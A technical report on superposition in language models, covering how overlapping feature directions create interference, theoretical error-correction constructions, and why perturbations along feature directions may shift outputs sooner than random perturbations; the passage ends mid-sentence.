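# Why small perturbations along feature directions can shift language model outputs more than random ones

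## Features, superposition and the perturbation experiment

A language model turns text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and computes its predictions from them. Many researchers think that particular directions in the space of these vectors represent properties of the text, called features, such as its language or the gender of the person it describes. Since 2024, several groups have slightly altered a model's vectors and measured how the output changed. They have often found that a change along a candidate feature direction has more effect than an equally large change along a random one, although the difference depends a good deal on how the random direction is chosen. One explanation assumes that models pack more features into their vectors than the vectors have dimensions, so the features interfere with each other and the model has to filter out the interference. Other explanations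 don't make this assumption.

### Activations and the residual stream

The models in these experiments are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a starting vector, its embedding, which a stack of layers then revises. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each token's vector separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in terms of a residual stream, a running vector for each token that equals its embedding plus everything earlier layers have added. Each layer reads from the stream by taking a linear projection of this vector and writes to it by adding its own result. After the last layer, a final linear map turns the vector into a score for every possible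 next token, and these scores determine the probabilities.

An activation here is the residual stream vector for one token at one layer. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models (768 in GPT-2 small) and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Later layers receive only activations, not the text itself. A perturbation experiment changes an activation without changing the prompt.

Elhage and colleagues made two relevant points about the residual stream. First, it has no privileged basis. If someone rotated the vector, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. So there is no reason to expect the individual coordinates to mean anything, and researchers have to find meaningful directions some other way. Second, the stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons writing to it. A single MLP layer typically has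 four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At that ratio, the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model together have a hundred times as many neurons as there are dimensions to carry their results.

### Features as directions

The assumption that features correspond to directions goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, wrote it as

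$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant vector (the bias), $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the unit vector for the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the strength of that feature. Most features have zero strength in most texts. The activation for a word in a French sentence about dogs would be the bias plus some amount of a "French" direction, a "dog" direction, and so on.

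This picture owes much of its appeal to older work on word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" lands near "queen". The definition of a feature is less settled. The word usually means a property of the input that the model both represents and uses, and it is harder to check that the model uses a property than that it represents it. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a linear projection can read many properties of the input even from networks with random weights, which have not been trained to use any of them. They also describe apparent exceptions to the one-direction-per-feature rule: days of the week and months seem to lie on circles in two-dimensional planes. Superposition requires only that many features are directions, so these cases do not contradict it. Bricken and colleagues took no side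 on whether models really consist of features or the formula is just a convenient description, though they thought that finding similar features in different models was some evidence that they do.

### Superposition and interference

A space of $m$ dimensions has at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. A model that represents more features than it has dimensions must therefore let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This works because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, and because most features are absent most of the time, so only a few are present at once to interfere with each other.

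Shi and colleagues work through a small case with three features whose directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and the inner product of any two is −1/2. A later layer can estimate a feature's strength by projecting the activation onto that feature's direction. The result is the feature's read-off. With the bias set to zero, the read-offs are as follows.

| Activation | Read-off 1 | Read-off 2 | Read-off 3 |
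|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 alone, strength 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Features 1 and 2, strength 1 each | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three, strength 1 each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No features, plus a push of 0.2 along direction 1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| No features, plus a push of 0.2 at right angles to direction 1 | 0 | 0.17 | −0.17 |

In the first row, features 2 and 3 are absent, but their read-offs are not zero. This false signal is called interference. A ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, removes it and returns the right answer, 1, 0, 0. In the second row, the ReLU picks out the right two features, but at half their strength. In the third row, the directions cancel, so the activation is the same as when no features are present, and no method of reading could distinguish the two cases. The scheme therefore works only when features rarely occur together.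 The last two rows show that an outside perturbation also produces interference.

For any number of features, and a perturbation $\mathbf{v}$, the read-off of feature $i$ is

$$r_i = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j) + \mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}$$

The first term is the true signal, the second is interference from other features, and the third is the effect of the perturbation. A layer could reduce the second term by projecting onto a direction other than $\mathbf{d}_i$, but with more features than dimensions, no choice of directions eliminates that term for every feature at once.

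Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, assumed that roughly 100 of some 20,000 features are active. A standard lower bound, given by Shi and colleagues, implies that 20,000 directions in 768 dimensions have a typical overlap of at least 0.035. Together, these figures give a way to estimate the second term in a real model. If the 100 active features are equally strong and their contributions have random signs, the errors add up to about 0.35 of a single feature's strength. Interference on that scale is the reason for proposing that networks need error correction, meaning some mechanism that removes interference and keeps the true signals.

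The idea of superposition is older, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the first clear demonstration that training can produce it. Their small networks squeezed a list of feature values $x$ into a shorter vector $h = Wx$ and then tried to rebuild the list as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$. The data were synthetic. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. In one experiment five features of unequal importance had to share two dimensions:

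- When the features were never zero, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest.
- When they were zero 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions.
- At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

A version without the ReLU never kept more features than it had dimensions. The table above suggests that this is because the ReLU erases negative interference without shrinking the true values. A negative bias $b$ can also push small positive interference below zero, though it shrinks the true values too.

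Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from this result. Four years later, *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) described the evidence that language models use superposition as still indirect. The main evidence it cited was the success of sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding candidate features.

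### Two ways to propose a feature direction

A trained language model comes with no list of its features, so an experimenter who wants to perturb the model along a feature must first propose a direction for it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network trained to write activations as the sum above. Its encoder computes strengths $f_i$, usually many more than the activation has dimensions. Its decoder multiplies each strength by a learned direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and adds the results. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activation and, in the original method, the sum of the strengths, which drives most of them to zero. The SAE's L0 is the average number of nonzero strengths per activation. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 directions on 8 billion activations from a 512-neuron layer. The experimenter chooses the number of directions, so it does not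 measure how many features the model has.

A contrastive direction needs a concept to start from. The experimenter writes two sets of prompts that differ in that one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and subtracts one average activation from the other:

$$\mathbf{d} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{1} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{2}$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{1}$ is the average activation over the first set of prompts, and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{2}$ is the average over the second. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used at least 30 matched pairs of prompts per concept, but the two sets need not match sentence by sentence. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) obtained a refusal direction from the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests.

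Neither method is known to give the model's true features. An SAE learns directions that reconstruct activations using only a few at a time, and these may differ from what the later layers use. In one of the checks Shi and colleagues collect, an automated test of how interpretable the directions are, SAEs with a large part of their weights frozen at random values scored almost as well as fully trained ones (0.87 against 0.90). A contrastive direction absorbs anything else that differs on average between the two sets of prompts, so it may blend several features. It can steer the model's text in the expected way and still not be a feature. A candidate that misses the true direction by some angle will behave partly like a random direction, so a weak effect in the experiments could come from either a poor candidate or a wrong theory.

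### The perturbation experiment

The basic procedure has four steps.

1. Run the model on a short text and record the activation $\mathbf{x}$ of the last token at an early layer.
2. Change $\mathbf{x}$ by a chosen amount along a chosen direction $\mathbf{d}$.
3. Put the changed activation back in place of the original and run the remaining layers.
4. Compare the result with that of the undisturbed run.

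The experimenter repeats this with increasingly large changes, other directions and other texts. Heimersheim and Mendel used ten-token pieces of web text, changed the activation near the start of GPT-2 small and measured the effect at the end. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used Gemma-2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model. They perturbed the activation at layer 2, measured the effect at the second-to-last layer and took the median over 30 texts. They wanted as many layers as possible between the two points because resistance to small changes grows with the number of layers.

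Step 4 allows two main measures. One is the L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, between the disturbed and undisturbed activations at a late layer. It registers any internal change, including changes that make no difference to the next token. The other is the KL divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities. In its usual form, with $p$ the original probabilities and $q$ the new ones, it is

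$$D = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

and it equals zero only when the two agree. A value of 0.5, which Heimersheim and Mendel used as a threshold, means that tokens drawn from the original distribution have on (geometric) average about 61% of their former probability. To compare directions, researchers ask how large a perturbation must be before the response passes such a threshold. A sensitive direction is one that gets there sooner.

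Step 2 also comes in two versions. The simpler one adds a vector:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\hat{\mathbf{d}}$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$ has length 1 and $\alpha$ sets the size. This generally changes the length of the activation as well as its direction. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as the activation itself, for example, turns it by 45 degrees and makes it 41% longer. The alternative is to rotate the activation towards $\mathbf{d}$ by an angle $\theta$ and hold its length constant:

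$$\mathbf{x}(\theta) = \cos\theta\;\mathbf{x} + \sin\theta\;\|\mathbf{x}\|\,\frac{\mathbf{d}_\perp}{\|\mathbf{d}_\perp\|}$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_\perp$ is the part of $\mathbf{d}$ perpendicular to $\mathbf{x}$. Finlayson and colleagues chose rotation after trying straight lines. Far along a straight line, the activation becomes very long, and in models that rescale each layer's input, the layers then add little more than a constant.

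Changing an activation's length has different effects from changing its direction. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) compared the two in Pythia-410M, a small open model, using changes that moved the activation the same straight-line distance. At the smallest distance, rotation raised the model's prediction error about 40 times as much as changing the length did. At a larger distance, changing the length cut accuracy on a grammar test by 20 percentage points, while rotation cut it by under 2. Adding a vector to an activation mixes these two effects in proportions that depend on the vector's direction. Rotation avoids this mixing, but the factor $\cos\theta$ scales down the original activation, and with it the features already present, by nearly a quarter at 40 degrees.

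The experiment tests whether a model responds sooner to perturbations along its feature directions than to equally large perturbations along other directions. If it does, the cause could be error correction for overlapping features or something more ordinary about the shape of the activation space.

The "small" perturbations in this setting are far from infinitesimal. When Heimersheim and Mendel rotated real GPT-2 activations in random directions, the KL divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. According to the conversion Vardhan and Teja give, a rotation by $\theta$ moves the activation a distance of $\|\mathbf{x}\|\sqrt{2(1-\cos\theta)}$, which at 40 degrees is 68% of the activation's length. Such perturbations are small in their effect and compared with the roughly 90 degrees that separate two random directions in 768 dimensions. The slope of the model's response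 at the original activation may therefore be a poor guide to what happens at the angles where the output begins to change.

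## Theory: why computing with overlapping features needs error correction

A network that computes in superposition has to keep features readable until they are used, as it would if it only stored them, and also derive new features from them, layer after layer. Both the old and the new features outnumber the dimensions that hold them. For example, a language model might combine "the text is in French" and "the sentence is about a pet" into "the next word is probably *chien*". Any error in reading the first two features then carries over into the third and into whatever later layers compute from it. The number of features that fit into a space therefore doesn't determine how many a network can use.

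The toy networks of Elhage, Hume and colleagues do almost no computation. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) designed networks that calculate logical functions of superposed features. Most later theory builds on their designs or offers competing ones.

### How accurate a read-off has to be

Hänni and colleagues treat each of $m$ features as either present (1) or absent (0), and assume that at most $s$ of them are present at once. The activation $\mathbf{x}$ has $d$ dimensions, fewer than $m$. They count a feature $f_k$ as represented with interference $\varepsilon$ if some read-off direction $\mathbf{r}_k$ satisfies

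$$|\mathbf{r}_k \cdot \mathbf{x} - f_k| < \varepsilon$$

on every input. If $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2, a threshold halfway between 0 and 1 always recovers the right value.

A common, weaker standard requires only that the read-off be higher on every input with the feature than on any input without it. This isn't enough for computation, because the gap between the two groups can be arbitrarily small. Hänni and colleagues gave an example with two features that meet the weaker standard, where no MLP layer of any width can output a vector in which the feature "both are present" also meets it. If the two features meet the stricter standard with a fixed $\varepsilon$, two neurons are enough to compute "both are present".

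### Computing the AND of every pair

Their main task, universal AND, is to determine for every pair of features whether both are present. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs. The obvious method gives each pair its own neuron, which computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(f_1 + f_2 - 1)$. The result is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise.

The more efficient method uses random, overlapping connections. Each neuron connects to each feature with a small probability $p$, always with weight 1, and has a bias of −1, so it outputs zero unless at least two of its features are present. To find the AND of two features, one averages the outputs of all the neurons that connect to both.

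Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and 1,000 features, $p$ is 0.05, and four features are present. Any pair of features shares about 25 neurons. The average reading for a pair is then as follows.

| State of the pair | Correct answer | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| Both present | 1 | 1.10 |
| One present | 0 | 0.15 |
| Neither present | 0 | 0.01 |

The errors come from shared neurons that also connect to another active feature. A threshold at 1/2 would easily separate the average readings for the different cases, though readings for individual pairs scatter around those averages. So 10,000 neurons can compute what would otherwise take half a million, provided that few features are present at once.

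In the paper's version, $p$ equals $\log^2 m/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of neurons. The error falls with $p$, so for a fixed number of active features it shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, the layer needs a width of $\tilde{O}(1/\varepsilon^2)$, where the tilde omits powers of $\log m$. The required width hardly depends on the number of features.

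This calculation assumes that each input feature has its own coordinate, without noise. If the inputs are also in superposition, each neuron sums noisy estimates of their values, and the errors accumulate. The paper's theorem for this case gives a width of $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon^2)$, while its abstract gives a larger one, $\tilde{O}(m^{2/3})$. Both are far smaller than the number of outputs, roughly $m^2/2$.

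Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough layer with random Gaussian weights represents all the pairwise ANDs. They took this as a reason to think that real networks could find such solutions. They pointed out that the result also helps explain why a property can be readable from a model's activations without the model using it.

### How interference grows from layer to layer

A small error is tolerable in a single layer, but it can quickly become a problem when a second layer computes with the results. As an example, suppose there are 20,000 features with random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, the size of GPT-2 small's activations, and 10 of the features are present at strength 1.

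*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) derives the exact distribution of the read-offs for random directions. With $k$ active features, the read-offs of the inactive ones follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation close to $\sqrt{k/d}$. Here that is $\sqrt{10/768}$, or about 0.11. The read-off of an inactive feature is therefore typically about 0.11 above or below 0, which is small compared with a true signal of 1.

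Now let the next layer read all 20,000 features and write each one to a new random direction, with no threshold in between. It writes the false readings along with the true ones. Each false reading is small, but there are 20,000 of them, and together their squares add up to about 260, against 10 for the true features. If $\sigma_t$ is the typical error after the features have been written $t$ times, then

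$$\sigma_{t+1}^2 \approx \sigma_t^2 + \frac{k + m\,\sigma_t^2}{d}$$

Once the false readings dominate, each layer multiplies the error by about $\sqrt{1 + m/d}$, which is 5.2 here. A threshold that sets each reading to 0 or 1 before the next layer writes it would stop this growth.

| Typical error on a read-off | 1st writing | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 0.11 | 0.60 | 3.1 | 16 |
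| Threshold at 0.5 between writings | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The threshold usually removes the old interference completely, and writing the features into 768 dimensions again creates new interference of 0.11. In roughly one reading out of eight, however, one of the 20,000 inactive features exceeds the threshold of 0.5 by chance. Raising the threshold to 0.55 reduces this to about one in 60 while missing few additional active features, because inactive features far outnumber active ones.

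Thresholds work much better when fewer features are active at once. With 20 active features, the typical error is 0.16, and about 20 absent features pass a threshold of 0.5, as many as are actually active. With 100 active features, the number Heimersheim and Mendel assumed for GPT-2, more than 1,600 absent features pass. Simple thresholds therefore could not remove the errors if 100 equally strong features with random directions were active in this space. If GPT-2 does compute in superposition, either fewer features matter at once or its feature directions are arranged better than random ones.

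Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, found the same kind of growth in a more general setting. They packed many small networks, or circuits, into one large network, with only a few circuits in use on any input. An earlier post on this scheme miscalculated the errors, which grew too large over several layers. Even in the corrected version, the error would multiply at each layer by about the square root of the total number of circuit neurons divided by the width of the large network if unused circuits responded to small inputs. The paper assumes they don't, so their neurons stay at zero and pass no noise on.

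Their largest error first appears in the second layer. They warned that a toy network with a single computing layer does not need to learn noise suppression, so its absence there would be little evidence about deeper networks.

### Error-correction layers

The threshold in the 768-dimensional example has an obvious flaw. It needs one unit for each of the 20,000 features, and a network with that many neurons to spare would have little use for superposition. Hänni and colleagues had to find a way to clean up $m$ features with only about $d$ neurons. Their error-correction layer works like this:

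1. Assign each feature a random set of about $\sqrt{d/s}$ neurons, and give each of these connections a random sign.
2. Read every feature from the incoming activation, and add its value, with the assigned signs, to its neurons. A single matrix does both.
3. Round each neuron's total to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2.
4. Treat each feature's signed set of neurons as its new direction.

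Step 3 rounds each total with a staircase function built from ReLUs, which is flat within 1/3 of each whole number and steep in between. Without interference, every total would be a whole number, the sum of a few 1s and −1s from the active features. Interference shifts the totals, but the errors from different features have random signs and largely cancel. If the remaining shift is under 1/3, rounding removes it entirely.

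The layer can fail in two ways. The shift at some neuron may exceed 1/3, or three or more active features may share a neuron, which puts the neuron's correct total outside the range. The proof shows that, with suitable sizes, the first failure almost never happens and the second does little damage. After the layer, the overlap between the new directions still produces an error of order $\sqrt{s/d}$, up to a logarithmic factor.

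A layer corrects errors if it receives a vector from which every feature can be read to within $\varepsilon$ and returns one that encodes the same features to within a smaller error. In the paper's lemma, the new error is $\varepsilon/c$, where $c$ is a large power of $\log m$. The lemma requires $\varepsilon$ to be small, about $1/\sqrt{d}$, and $m$ to be at most about $d^{1.5}$.

A deep network can then alternate between layers that compute and layers that correct errors. Hänni and colleagues wrote that without the correcting layers, the error would "potentially" grow exponentially. With these layers, a network of width $\tilde{O}(m^{2/3}s^2)$ and depth $2L$ can reproduce a logical circuit of width $m$ and depth $L$ on all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs, where $L$ can be as large as any fixed power of $m$. For a fixed number of active features, this means a network of width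 $d$ can reproduce a circuit of width $\tilde{O}(d^{1.5})$.

Rounding removes small errors whether they come from other features or from an experimenter. Hänni and colleagues therefore expected networks that compute in superposition to undo small perturbations and to respond nonlinearly to changes along specific directions.

The theorem applies as $m$ becomes very large, and its design would not work at the size of GPT-2 small. With 768 dimensions and 20,000 features, 10 of them active, each neuron would serve about 230 features. Their read-off errors of 0.11 would add up to about 1.7, five times the staircase's error tolerance. A trained model of that size would have to correct errors some other way or handle fewer features.

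### How many features a layer can compute

The number of features that a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, but Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that the layer can compute far fewer. They considered networks whose parameters can be set to compute any chosen list of $m'$ pairwise ANDs.

Their lower bound comes from a counting argument. Different lists need different parameter settings, and specifying one list takes on the order of $m' \log m'$ bits. A network made of a few $d \times d$ matrices, with a fixed number of bits per entry, holds on the order of $d^2$ bits. So $d$ must be at least of order $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$, and a layer of $d$ neurons can compute at most $O(d^2/\log d)$ features. For 768 neurons, $d^2/\log d$ is about 62,000, though the proof doesn't determine the constant factor. The bound holds for any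 activation function, and even if the network is wrong on a fixed share of inputs.

Universal AND is consistent with this limit, even though a layer of width $\sqrt{m}$ represents about $m^2/2$ outputs. It is one fixed function, so there is no list of pairs to encode. The read-off directions specify which pairs matter, and a later layer needs parameters for each direction it uses. Hänni and colleagues estimate that a layer can both store and compute with about $d^2$ features.

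Adler and Shavit also designed a network that nearly reaches their bound, with $O(\sqrt{m'}\log m')$ neurons. For inputs that take part in few ANDs, they give each output its own random set of neurons and send both of its inputs there, whereas Hänni and colleagues assign random sets to the inputs and rely on the overlaps between them. A series of biases and ReLUs then pushes values below 1/2 to 0 and values near 1 to 1. This removes the interference after each stage, so any number of stages can follow. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) likewise links the near-quadratic capacity to this repeated thresholding. The design requires extremely sparse inputs. The basic version allows two active inputs, and allowing $v$ multiplies the width by a factor of order $v\,2^v \log m$, which at $v = 10$ is over 10,000 even before the logarithm.

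The main results, in one notation, are these:

| Source | Task | Width $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Hänni and colleagues | All pairwise ANDs of $m$ superposed features, one layer | $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Hänni and colleagues | Deep circuits of width $m$ | $\tilde{O}(m^{2/3}s^2)$ |
| Adler and Shavit | Any list of $m'$ pairwise ANDs, by construction | $O(\sqrt{m'}\log m')$ |
| Adler and Shavit | The same, minimum for any method | $\Omega(\sqrt{m'\log m'})$ |
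| Linsefors and Bushnaq | $T$ circuits of width $w$, at most $z$ in use | $\tilde{O}(z\,w\sqrt{T})$ |

All of these leave out constants, which makes them hard to apply to a model of a given size. Li and colleagues worked out the constants for a narrower question: how many dimensions must an activation have if threshold units are to read every pairwise AND from it correctly? Each AND gets its own unit, so only the dimensions of the activation are scarce. With random directions and the best choice of threshold, the answer is approximately

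$$d = k\,(3\lambda_1 + \lambda_0)^2$$

Here $\lambda_1$ is the level that one out of $k$ standard normal values exceeds on average, and $\lambda_0$ is the same for the $m - k$ inactive features. With 20,000 features, this comes to about 600 dimensions when 10 are active and about 1,560 when 20 are. By this estimate, an activation with 768 dimensions could support all 200 million pairwise ANDs with 10 active features but not with 20.

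### Interference in the weights

Only 10 of the 20,000 features in the 768-dimensional example are active, but the growth factor depends on all of them because the connections for the inactive features are still there. Linsefors and Bushnaq made this point about their circuits, whose weights remain in the network when a circuit is not in use. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied the same effect by looking at the weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

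If two layers both hold their features in superposition, the connections between those features must be in superposition too. Multiplying out a model's matrices gives the effective weight from each feature in one layer to each feature in the next. Many of these weights reflect only the overlap between feature directions. They don't help the model's predictions and may harm them. Olah and colleagues call them interference weights.

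They went back to the toy network of Elhage, Hume and colleagues, whose task is to rebuild its input. Ideally, each feature would connect only to itself. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the trained network also had many interference weights, which connect unrelated features. When they trained a second network from a different random start, the useful weights were large and positive in both networks, but the interference weights in the two networks were unrelated. In a more complicated network with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights would not separate the two kinds. The researchers asked readers to treat all this with low confidence, like early results shared at a lab meeting.

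A follow-up, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), found such weights in a trained one-layer transformer language model with 256-dimensional activations. After the token "IN", the largest direct weight promoted "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Contributions from other parts of the model usually outweighed its effect. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output raised the prediction loss by only 0.01 nats.

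This is some of the most direct evidence that superposition leaves interference in a real model's connections. It has less bearing on error correction, because a one-layer model has no later layer to correct the result and the follow-up did not test how the model responds to perturbed activations.

### From possible networks to trained ones

The constructions show that a network could compute in superposition if it corrected its errors, but they leave open whether training leads to anything similar. Hänni and colleagues noted that their framework might not describe real networks well. For example, features may take more than two values, and many may not be sparse, though they considered sparsity an open question for language models. They also acknowledged that their overall view of the computation "could turn out to be thoroughly confused".

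Transformers also differ in architecture from the plain stacks of MLP layers that most of this theory covers. Transformer layers only add to the residual stream, so a feature can pass through many of them without being read and rewritten. Errors may therefore build up more slowly than in the 768-dimensional example, where every layer rewrites every feature.

The forum post *Block structured computation in superposition* describes a design that has no error because it avoids noise in the first place. Its author tested a version that fits 16,384 random circuits, each 8 neurons wide, into one layer of 1,280 neurons. The author doubts that any scheme that leaves noise in its intermediate layers can work.

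Small trained networks give mixed support. According to Adler and Shavit, the technique of giving each output its own set of neurons appeared in the ordinarily trained networks of *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025). In *Compressed Computation* (2025), Newgas trained networks on the universal AND task itself and got dense circuits, unlike the sparse random connections in the original proof. Bhagat and colleagues argue in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) that a small network that had looked like an example of computation in superposition probably isn't one.

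When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim introduced their own experiments in June 2026, they described the existing evidence for computation in superposition in language models as "only theoretical". But the theory does imply, regardless of the details of any construction, that if a model repeatedly computes with many more features than it has dimensions, and its intermediate results are noisy, then something in it must keep the noise from growing.

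## Theory: how thresholds make feature directions more sensitive than random ones

If language models use something like thresholds to suppress interference, their response to a perturbation should depend on both its length and how it is divided among the read-offs. From this idea, Heimersheim and Mendel predicted that real activations would lie on plateaus, where small perturbations have little effect, and that a plateau would end sooner in a feature direction than in a random one.

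Unless a sentence names a source, the numbers below are illustrative calculations made for this report. Most assume 24,576 features with random directions in 768 dimensions, or 32 features per dimension.

### How a perturbation spreads over the read-offs

If a perturbation $\mathbf{v}$ of length $\alpha$ points along feature 1, read-off 1 changes by $\alpha$. The other feature directions are nearly perpendicular to it, so their read-offs change much less.

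A random perturbation is spread across all directions. The squared components of a unit vector along $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, so their average is $1/d$ and a typical component is $1/\sqrt{d}$. A random unit vector's projection onto any given feature direction has the same typical size. In 768 dimensions, a random perturbation therefore typically changes each read-off by about 0.036 times the perturbation's length.

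With 24,576 read-offs, some will change by a good deal more than that. The changes roughly follow a bell curve, on which the share of values more than $t$ standard deviations above the average is about $e^{-t^2/2}$. The largest of $m$ values is then about $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ standard deviations above the average, and the largest change in any read-off is

$$\alpha\,\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{d}}$$

Suppose that all read-offs start at zero and the network ignores any below a threshold $\tau$. A perturbation along a feature crosses the threshold at length $\tau$, while a random one must be $\sqrt{d/(2\ln m)}$ times as long, which is 6.2 times here. At this size, the formula somewhat overestimates the extremes of the bell curve, placing them at 4.5 standard deviations. Li and colleagues use the exact level for a finite number of features, which is 3.9 standard deviations here and raises the factor to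 7.0.

The number of features has little effect on the factor, which would still be 5.8 with a million of them. The number of dimensions matters more, since quadrupling it would roughly double the factor.

This argument holds even if the features don't overlap. With 768 perpendicular features, the factor would be about 9. Lawrence Chan made the same general point in a comment on Heimersheim and Mendel's post, noting that most directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so a small random perturbation hardly changes any particular read-off. Superposition does, however, give the network a reason to have thresholds.

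### Every direction has a plateau

In their summary, Heimersheim and Mendel predict that small variations along a feature direction should not affect the output, and that perturbations towards a feature should change it earlier than random ones. These predictions can both be true because a threshold removes small values whether they come from interference or from a weak push along a feature. With a threshold of 0.5, a push of 0.3 along an inactive feature disappears just as interference of 0.3 would. The plateau therefore extends in every direction, but it ends at a length of 0.5 along a feature and at about 3.5 in a random direction.

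The gap is smaller if the activation already contains interference. With ten features active at strength 1, the highest read-off among the inactive features is about 0.46 before any perturbation. A random perturbation of length about 1.4 then lifts some inactive feature over the threshold in half of all cases. A push along one chosen feature still has to be about 0.5 long, so the ratio between the two lengths falls from seven to about three. The predicted difference between feature directions and random ones shrinks as a network operates closer to its capacity.

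Active features respond differently from inactive ones. If a threshold turns each read-off into 0 or 1, pushing further along an active feature changes nothing, and pushing in the opposite direction has an effect only once the push exceeds 0.5. Heimersheim and Mendel noted that their explanation covers switching on inactive features, not weakening active ones.

This omission matters when the experimenter rotates the activation instead of adding to it. Typical interference depends only on the activation's length, which rotation holds constant. A rotation towards a random direction therefore replaces the old false readings with new ones of the same typical size. It also weakens all the active features, which fall to half their strength at 60 degrees. With interference included, the weakest of ten active features would drop below the threshold at around 47 degrees. A rotation towards an inactive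 feature would switch that feature on at about 9 degrees. The plateaus in GPT-2 extend roughly 40 degrees, which is not far from 47, but this could easily be a coincidence because nobody knows how strong GPT-2's features are or where its thresholds lie.

Heimersheim and Mendel used the difference between two real activations because they did not have single feature directions to test. They estimated that this difference would contain a couple of hundred features, about half of them with a negative sign, and expected it to concentrate the perturbation enough to cross a threshold sooner than a random direction would. With 200 equally strong features, though, each receives only 0.07 of the perturbation's length. With interference added, the largest positive read-off is about 0.16, compared with 0.14 for a random direction. The plateau would end only about a tenth sooner, unless a few strong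 features dominate the activation difference.

### Why overlap alone is not enough

The argument so far assumes a hard threshold. A network without a threshold could still respond to all its read-offs at once, and a natural measure of that response is the sum of their squares. This sum is hardly larger along a feature direction than along a random one, even though the feature direction makes one read-off very large.

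The three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane show why. A push of length 1 along direction 1 gives read-offs of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, whose squares add up to 1.5. A push of the same length at right angles to it gives 0, 0.87 and −0.87, whose squares also add up to 1.5. The sum is the same for every other direction in the plane. According to a theorem in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, a set of unit-length feature directions has the lowest possible average squared overlap exactly when the squared read-offs add up to $m/d$ in every direction. So when features are packed with the least interference, the sum of squares is the same for a feature direction as for any other.

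Random feature directions come close to this. With 24,576 of them in 768 dimensions, the squares add up to about 32 for a random direction and about 33 along a feature, where the feature itself contributes 1 and the others contribute 32. The fourth powers add up to about 0.12 for a random direction and 1.12 along a feature. This relative difference is much larger because raising numbers to a higher power shrinks small ones much more than those near 1.

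| Exponent | Sum for a random direction | Sum along a feature | Sum along the top axis | Length needed in a random direction, relative to a feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 33 | 44 | 1.02 |
| 2.3 | 13.3 | 14.3 | 19.4 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 1.84 | 2.84 | 3.00 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 1.12 | 0.24 | 1.73 |
| 6 | 0.0008 | 1.0008 | 0.002 | 3.3 |

The sums are for perturbations of length 1. The top axis is the direction with the largest sum of squares. It exists because 24,576 random directions are never spread perfectly evenly, and it is a mixture of thousands of features. With an exponent of 2, the top axis is more sensitive than any single feature. The features become more sensitive than the top axis only when the exponent exceeds about 3.

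Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gave a more general form of this argument, which also covers features of unequal importance. If the response depends on a weighted sum of squares, that sum can be rewritten as

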